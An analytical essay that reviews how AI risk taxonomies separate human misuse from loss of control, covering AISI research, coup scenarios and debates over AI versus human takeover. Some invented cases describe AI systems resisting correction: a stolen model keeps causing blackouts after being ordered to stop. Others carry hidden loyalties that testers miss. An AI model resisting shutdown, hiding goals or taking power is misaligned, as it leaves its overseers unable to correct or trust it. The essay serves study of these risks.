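The meaning of "loss of control" widened while that of "accident" narrowed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) follows the international report in distinguishing passive from active loss of control. In the passive kind, people hand important decisions to machines because they trust the machines or because their competitors are doing the same. This can happen without any machine disobeying, and competition makes it a structural risk. In the active kind, machines evade or oppose human oversight, either through unintended behaviour or because someone designed them to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people might deliberately release machines that act with great independence.

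Loss of control can therefore result from misuse, misalignment or competition. The UK summit's two headings overlap because misuse is a cause of harm and loss of control is an outcome that misuse can produce. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing misuse with misalignment, which is also a cause. They say they chose their areas by features such as intent, not by "concrete risk domains such as cyber offense or loss of human control".

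Researchers also disagree about how serious a loss of control must be. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes an AI policy practitioner who calls the term "poorly defined to date". It also points out that a chatbot that gets round a safety rule has technically escaped control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) instead adopts the international report's definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. That definition suits the paper's subject, emergency plans for catastrophes.

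*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that most accounts of loss of control never define control. Its definition includes deciding what one wants as well as getting it. By that definition, people could lose control to machines that obeyed every order, if the machines had shaped what people wanted.

### How often lists of risks blame people or machines

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected existing classifications of AI risk to compare them. They found 17,288 articles through database searches, reference lists and experts. They screened 7,945 titles and abstracts, and stopped when their software indicated that the rest were unlikely to be relevant. After adding documents that experts recommended later, they had 74 documents and extracted 1,725 risks from them.

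They then coded each risk by cause, intent and timing, where the source gave enough detail. They attributed 42 per cent to a decision or action by an AI system and 38 per cent to one by humans. The other 21 per cent arose from both together or had no clear cause. (The figures total 101 because of rounding.) They classed 35 per cent as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional, and the intent behind the rest was unclear from the sources.

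The literature as a whole therefore gives roughly equal space to human and machine causes. But the 38 per cent includes harm that people cause through carelessness as well as misuse. "Intentional" here means that the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal, whether the goal is a person's or a machine's. The figures count how often authors list a risk, not how likely or severe it is.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that coding each risk twice would have made errors less likely, and that no outside coders have tested the scheme. They also recognise that sorting risks into human-caused and machine-caused is too simple, because many risks come from the interaction of the two. Their separate classification by type of harm has an entry for dangerous capabilities that covers malicious people, misaligned machines and technical failures.

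### A stolen model that goes too far

An invented case shows how the schemes handle a mixture of misuse and loss of control. A thief copies the weights of a company's best model and runs it on rented computers. The model obeys when the thief orders it to black out a city until the power company pays a ransom. It then works out that engineers could bring in electricity from neighbouring cities, so it blacks those out too. The thief, who wanted money and fears a manhunt, orders the model to stop, but it carries on.

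The first blackout is human misuse, because the model is serving the thief's purpose. The others are misalignment, because the model has taken the order further than the thief wanted. When it ignores the order to stop and nobody else can stop it, there is also a loss of control. The published schemes divide the story in different ways:

| Scheme | Blackout the thief ordered | Blackouts nobody ordered |
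|---|---|---|
| Accidents (2016) and malicious use (2018) | Malicious use | Closest to an accident |
| Six types by creators' intentions (2023) | Type 3, 4 or 5 | The same type |
| Misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (2025) | Misuse, and arguably misalignment | Misalignment |
| The EU's specified risks (2025) | Cyber offence | Cyber offence and loss of control |
| Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (2026) | Malicious use | Malfunction |

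Neither paper clearly covers the later blackouts. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) describes an accident as a case in which a designer has a task in mind and the system built for that task does something harmful and unexpected. But causing a blackout was never a task the company had in mind for this model. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) would cover the thief's attack, but it leaves unintended harm to safety researchers.

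The decision tree in *TASRA* has no question about the thief, who didn't create the model. The company is a unified group that expected its model to affect society and meant no harm. If it foresaw a substantial risk, the tree leads to wilful indifference, and if not, to "worse than expected". But Critch and Russell's discussion of criminal weaponisation includes someone adapting delivery-drone software to carry explosives, which suggests that a stolen model belongs in that category. The tree also has no question about whether the machine obeyed, so all the blackouts fall under the same type.

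Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its *developer's* intent. A model that obeys a thief can fit both this definition and their definition of misuse, so even the first blackout may count as both. Because the standard is the developer's intent, their definitions don't mark the point at which the thief loses control. Their advice to combine safeguards is still useful, but the company has to follow it before the theft, by protecting the weights or training the model to refuse, because it can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computers.

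The EU's list handles this story well because a company has to assess both cyber offence and loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* covers each half of the story under a separate heading, but neither heading describes how the thief's order led to the later blackouts. Slattery and colleagues would have to give each risk a single cause, so if a source listed the whole story as one risk, they would code its cause as "other", along with risks whose sources didn't make clear who or what was responsible.

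## Whether the separation has helped or hurt the setting of priorities

Governments and companies use published schemes for classifying AI risks mainly to decide what to test, whom to hire and which dangers to tackle first. Separate categories for misuse and loss of control could help with those decisions, even though some cases, such as a stolen model, fit badly into most of the schemes.

### The case for separate categories

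The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, assigns misuse to its Safeguards Analysis team and loss of control to its Control and Alignment teams, according to a post about its technical work. The two jobs require different knowledge. An expert on how criminals get round a chatbot's refusals may not know how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities from its testers.

Misuse and loss of control also need different tests, as the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* shows. To study criminal misuse, the institute asks a range of models for technical help with crimes and grades each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. To study loss of control, it has written 50 tasks that test the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. A model might refuse to help with any crime and still be very good at copying itself, so a single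 danger score would be a poor guide to what needs fixing.

Separate categories also make it easier to decide who should act. Police can arrest a fraudster, and the threat of prison may deter others, but neither measure works on a machine. The institute's researchers who study criminal misuse can work with the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing, whereas no ministry has long experience of machines that resist correction.

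The separation may help most by protecting work on loss of control. Criminals already use AI, and their victims can complain to newspapers and members of parliament, whereas no superintelligence has yet escaped control and harmed anyone. If the two dangers were grouped together, a minister could spend the whole budget on crime and claim to have dealt with the risks of AI.

### What the separation can hide

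Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the usual division into misuse and accidents has done harm. They say that people often study each danger in isolation from its social setting, and that this plausibly explains why hardly anyone has noticed that aligning a machine can make it easier to misuse. They don't test this explanation, but it is at least consistent with the history. Wiener pointed out in 1964, long before the formal categories existed, that obedient machines free their owners from needing other people's cooperation.

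Separating misuse from misalignment also lets an institution focus on whichever danger embarrasses it less. An AI company can worry about its customers, and a government about criminals and foreign powers, without asking what harm it might do with the machine. If misuse means harm by outsiders and misalignment means harm by the machine, the builders appear only as people trying to prevent both.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about the models that companies use internally, describes a case that the separation of misuse from loss of control leaves out. An AI company's executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to its next system and eventually use it to consolidate power. Controls on customers would not stop them, because they aren't customers. Tests for misalignment might not find a problem, since the system does what the executive wants.

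Academic work on the most extreme risks seems to have the same gap. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered politics or the power of large technology companies. They want researchers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how AI already fits into society. But they found these papers by searching for phrases such as "existential risk", "uncontrolled AI" and "rogue AI". That search favours papers about loss of control, so the review can't show that scholars in general neglect corporate power.

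### How alignment can make misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine some of the techniques AI companies use to align their models and ask who could misuse each one.

The most common method is training on feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers use its scores to train the first model. In a variant called constitutional AI, a language model makes the comparisons. Developers usually want a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make it more likely to answer dangerous questions accurately, and only the training for harmlessness counteracts this. Users keep finding prompts that bring these aims into conflict, and a small amount of further training can remove all of a model's refusals.

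Another technique, representation engineering, works on a model's internal activity. For instance, researchers can find a pattern that corresponds to honesty and strengthen it, or just as easily weaken it. The technique requires access to the model's internals, so only the developers and people who have stolen the weights can use it on a closed model, but anyone can use it on a model whose weights are public.

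It is uncertain whether ordinary users could cause a catastrophe this way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies from 2024 in which access to a language model made no significant difference to the viability of people's plans for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. They also cite newer company reports suggesting that models are becoming more useful for such tasks. They think a disaster would eventually become likely if users could still get round an AGI's safeguards, because an AGI could by definition do what a group of very capable experts can.

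The machine's designers could do even more damage, because they can retrain it whenever they like. A machine aligned with everybody's interests should be useless to a tyrant, since it would serve the tyrant's victims too, but that protection would last only until somebody with access retrained it, perhaps on a government's orders.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned machine shares its owner's present goals, while a dynamically aligned one adjusts as those goals change. The general's machine that ignored the ceasefire was only statically aligned. A dynamically aligned machine would have stopped fighting when he told it to, and would also have started again if he had ordered a second invasion.

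Some techniques escape the tradeoff better than others:

| Technique | How it reduces the risk from misalignment | How it affects misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Training on feedback | Rewards the answers that people prefer | Makes the model more useful to bad users too, and lets anyone who can retrain it remove its refusals |
| Representation engineering | Strengthens traits such as honesty | Lets anyone with access to the model's internals weaken the same traits |
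| Corrigibility (openness to correction) | Lets people change a mistaken goal | Lets whoever is in charge substitute a harmful goal |
| Robustness | Keeps behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations | Makes the model harder to trick, though a badly chosen goal may also become harder to change |
| AI control | Limits what a model can do even if it is misaligned | Can restrict bad users if operators know who is using the model and how |

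Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider robustness a good candidate for easing the tradeoff, and they consider AI control promising but difficult. Both work better against misuse by users than by owners, because an owner can choose a harmful goal before making a model robust, and whoever operates the controls decides what the model is forbidden to do.

They therefore put much of their hope in governance. Slowing a race between companies or countries would give everyone more time to prevent both kinds of catastrophe. Independent risk assessments, clear legal liability and checks on who buys computing power could also reduce one danger without increasing the other. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge. It helps independent safety researchers and prevents a monopoly, but it also gives the model to people who want to misuse it.

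Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge an important gap in the argument. They looked at only a few techniques and inferred each one's effect on misuse from how it works. Nobody has measured how much a given improvement in alignment raises the risk of a catastrophe caused by people. They add that even if alignment does raise that risk, it may still be worth having, because it could reduce the risk of losing control of AI by more.

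### Coups with obedient machines

The research organisation Forethought has tried to make the danger from AI's builders and from rulers as concrete as the danger from machines. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could seize a country with the help of AI systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

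Machines openly loyal to one ruler could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse the ruler's orders, much as Drexler had feared. Secret loyalty is harder to guard against. A company's chief executive could have AI workers build a new system that appears to serve the public but serves the executive, and that system could pass the loyalty on to its successors. A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup or take over a country's robot weapons.

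In an invented story, the American government puts Nathan Reeves in charge of a national project to build a superintelligence. He replaces his researchers with machines that obey only him. Fearing what the Pentagon will do with his technology, he has them make every later system secretly loyal to him, and testers fail to detect it. When the President tries to escalate a conflict, robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state. Like many characters in earlier fiction, he acts partly to stop others from misusing a machine.

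The robots serve Reeves's purpose, so his coup is human misuse. To the generals it looks like a loss of control, because their weapons have stopped obeying them. The best protection would also come from research on misalignment, because an auditor searching for hidden goals doesn't need to know whether a machine acquired them by accident or a person put them there. Describing this danger requires both categories, and a team responsible for only one could reasonably assume that the other team was dealing with it.

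Tom Davidson, one of the report's three writers, thinks AI-enabled coups are about as important as a takeover by AI, but much more neglected. He lists audits, transparency about what AI can do, monitoring of AI systems and better computer security as measures against both. He also suggests that warning governments about coups might persuade them to slow AI development even if they doubt that machines will become misaligned.

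Warning about coups could backfire. One commenter pointed out that a leader who believed the warning might install loyal allies in the AI companies and race faster against China. Fear of somebody else's coup would then give the leader a reason to concentrate power. Davidson's preferred measures depend on rivals agreeing to restrain one another, which he thinks is in their interest as long as none of them knows who would win.

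A ruler who uses machines to seize power may also be less secure than it seems. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) starts from the observation that rulers both need and fear their armed forces. AI makes the state more capable, but it also makes the ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that supply them. A dictator who has replaced the army with machines no longer has to worry about generals mutinying, but has to worry about the supplier and, if the machines are misaligned, about the machines.

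### Would a human takeover be worse?

Scott Alexander put loss of control first in 2015, which makes sense if a human tyrant would do much less harm than a misaligned superintelligence. Davidson questioned this ranking in a rough research note for Forethought, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He leans towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by humans.

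His main reason is that AI systems may have better values than people. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty in humans, while developers reward models for being kind, patient and honest, and can watch them much more closely than society can watch a person. But a human or machine that took over the world would not be average. The human would probably be unusually ruthless, and might be sadistic or vengeful, while the machine's training would have failed, at least in teaching it not to seize power.

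Davidson thinks that developers could fail only partly, giving a machine decent aims but not getting it to accept correction. It would then take over to do something that people recognised as good. He also expects a superintelligence to avoid catastrophic blunders that a human ruler might make, though a ruler advised by one could avoid them too.

Davidson gives a strong objection to his own view. Future models will probably get most of their training from automated tasks that reward finishing a job efficiently, and much less from training in kindness. A model trained this way might not be cruel, but it could fill the future with something of no value to anyone. So the pleasant manners of current chatbots are weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do.

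Others had reached the opposite conclusion. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that people at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, had often discussed the question. The commenter and various others had decided that a human takeover would probably be better. Neither side has much evidence, because there has been no AI takeover and no human takeover using superintelligence.

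Davidson wrote that work on preventing coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people worked on it. A reader objected that, on those figures, a coup might even be desirable. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a human takeover would destroy 10 per cent of it. If the chance of an AI takeover were 20 per cent, and a human takeover would prevent it, the human takeover would reduce the expected loss from 20 to 10 per cent.

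The calculation assumes that a coup is as likely to replace an AI takeover as a future without one. Another participant doubted this, arguing that most people would oppose the coup, so its leader would have to rely on machines with few humans to watch them. That would give misaligned machines their best chance to seize power for themselves. If the machines handed power to the leader instead, they were probably aligned, and an AI takeover would have been unlikely even without the coup.

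Even then, misaligned machines might leave the leader in place for a while because a human figurehead was useful. One participant asked whether that would count as a human takeover or an AI takeover, and left the question open. More careful wording would not remove the difficulty, because the leader would sincerely believe that the machines were obedient and outsiders would have no way to tell whether they were.

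*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought paper, lists both takeovers among the great challenges that advanced AI will bring, without ranking them. It argues that an aligned superintelligence could not be relied on to solve all the other problems, contrary to the common view that everything depends on alignment. Some problems may arrive before the superintelligence does, and others need agreements that are possible only in advance. For example, countries might accept a plan to share power while none of them knows who will be ahead, but the winner would have little reason to accept it afterwards.

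The paper also explains why a human takeover might be permanent. Earlier tyrannies ended partly because tyrants died and their followers changed their minds. But AI supporters could keep the same values indefinitely, and the regime could copy those values very accurately.

### Kokotajlo changes his mind

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who left OpenAI in 2024, used to think that the best way to stop bad people from seizing power with AGI was for good people to build it first. He also opposed openness, because he expected it to cause an intense race in which somebody would neglect safety or use AGI aggressively. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he says he didn't take concentration of power seriously enough and has changed his mind about both points.

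Kokotajlo now expects the race to happen anyway. He thinks the leaders of whichever company builds AGI first will keep it secret for months while they use it to build something more powerful. He expects them to tell the White House, partly so that the President treats any whistleblower as a traitor. China will probably find out through spying, as the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project, which had kept its secrets from Congress.

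Secrecy would make both dangers worse. Only a few dozen people would be checking whether the machine was aligned, and an even smaller group would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks this group would most likely believe a misaligned machine was safe. If the machine turned out to be aligned, the same people would have unprecedented power. Even well-meaning leaders might be tempted to abuse it, for example to avoid a trial for their reckless decisions.

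He now wants companies to tell the public what their best systems can do and to publish the evidence that those systems are safe. At least ten thousand outside researchers could study the systems under close monitoring, but the weights would stay secret so that terrorists couldn't get them. This is more limited than the openness that OpenAI's founders promised in 2015, and it deals better with both misuse and loss of control. Outsiders could find faults and object to abuses without being able to run the systems themselves.

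Publishing everything Kokotajlo asks for would not settle who chooses the machine's goals. A company could publish it all and still build a machine that served the company. One commenter argued that the choice of goals decides who holds power, and that nobody knows a reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity. Kokotajlo himself says that the same few people would still make the important decisions, though with input from more people.

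Kokotajlo doesn't separate misuse from misalignment either. His list of types of misalignment includes a machine that does exactly what its creators intended, when the creators were selfish or reckless. Most researchers would call that misuse, but he counts it as misalignment because better versions of the creators would not have endorsed the result. His broader definition accounts for the builders' faults, but it would be a poor guide for an engineer, who cannot correct an employer's character by changing a training method.

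### If nobody can control it

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, think this attention to owners is a mistake. In the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "anyone" includes careful, well-intentioned builders as well as reckless ones. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can reliably choose what a system will end up wanting. Because they think a superintelligence with even slightly strange goals would use the world's resources for those goals instead of keeping people alive, they want an international agreement to stop anyone from building one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls such views the "extinction doctrine".

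The balance between the risks of misuse and loss of control depends on whether control is possible. Let *p* be the chance that the builders of a superintelligence can control it. They can misuse it only if they can control it, so if a fraction *m* of builders would abuse that power, the risk of misuse is *pm* and the risk of losing control is 1 − *p*. If *p* and *m* are both 0.5, the risks are 25 and 50 per cent, and both deserve attention. Yudkowsky and Soares think that *p* is close to zero with current methods. If they are right, everyone will die whether a dictator or a democracy wins the race to build it.

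The calculation doesn't cover weaker machines. Davidson and colleagues are concerned with systems that surpass human experts in the skills needed for a coup, and people might be able to control those for some time before anyone built a superintelligence. A coup could therefore happen first even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what comes later. The new ruler might then build the superintelligence that kills everyone, without a parliament or free press to oppose the project.

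A worldwide halt would prevent both dangers from superintelligence if every country complied. But somebody would need the power to inspect computers everywhere, a drawback that Joy and his critics had already discussed in 2000. Criminals and governments would also still have existing models, so supporters of a halt would need separate rules for those models.

### What institutions put first

At first sight, the British government seems to have given priority to misuse, the more convenient danger. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks the institute would study, and said that he had set up a team on criminal misuse. He mentioned only near the end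 that risks might also come "from the models themselves".

The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported fears that the government was turning from safety to national security. The Independent noted that the institute already worked on the risk of AI becoming autonomous, and critics could reasonably wonder whether that work would continue. Kyle insisted that the work wouldn't change, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start, according to Fortune (2025).

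The institute kept working on loss of control after its name changed, though it dropped bias and freedom of speech. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI follow human intentions. In the UK government's announcement, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". The fund began with just over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The new name is therefore a poor guide to how the institute treats misuse and loss of control.

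Its research agenda is better evidence of its priorities. Three of the six areas it lists are mainly about misuse: cyberattacks, crime and dangerous science. A fourth, "Autonomous Systems", covers both "the misuse of AI systems escalating out of control" and systems that do harm without meaningful human oversight. The first phrase would include the thief who used a stolen model to cause a blackout that hit more cities than he intended. But the detailed plans for this area are mostly about models that might evade their developers' control.

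None of the six headings refers to a government or an AI company that misuses its own machines. The institute says it can't publish everything it does, so it may be working on such misuse. But it is part of a government and needs AI companies' cooperation to test their models, so it is unlikely to investigate either.

Staffing figures for the whole field don't show how people divide their effort between misuse and loss of control. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff were working on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. It sorts the technical organisations by subjects such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Interpretability could expose a goal that arose by accident or one that someone had planted, so these totals can't be split between the two problems. The analysis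 lists one technical organisation, with two staff, under "lock-in risk", the danger that a regime or set of values becomes permanent. It lists Forethought, with eight staff, among the non-technical organisations. Readers objected that the estimate misses many academics and counts some people who work on other subjects.

Funding is also hard to divide by kind of danger, because the summary table in the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists donations by funder and has no column for the danger they address. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) finds that the share of developments in the field concerning foundations and strategy fell from 67 per cent in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent by 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 per cent. Questions about who should own a superintelligence fit more naturally under strategy, so they may have received less attention as a result. However, the field has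 grown so much that a smaller share of it can still amount to more work.

Some companies promise extra safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of ability. These thresholds have the same problem, because an ability such as advanced autonomy, which Microsoft tracks, could matter for either misuse or loss of control. None of the three capabilities on Microsoft's list concerns how much power its own executives may gain from a model.

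Nobody seems to have measured whether the separation itself changed any of these priorities. A researcher could sort grants and job advertisements from before and after 2016 by the danger they address, but even a clear change would be hard to attribute to the separation, because AI also became much more capable during those years. Another study could give officials the same cases under different headings and compare their decisions. Without such studies, claims that the separation has helped or harmed priorities rest on plausible arguments and a few examples.
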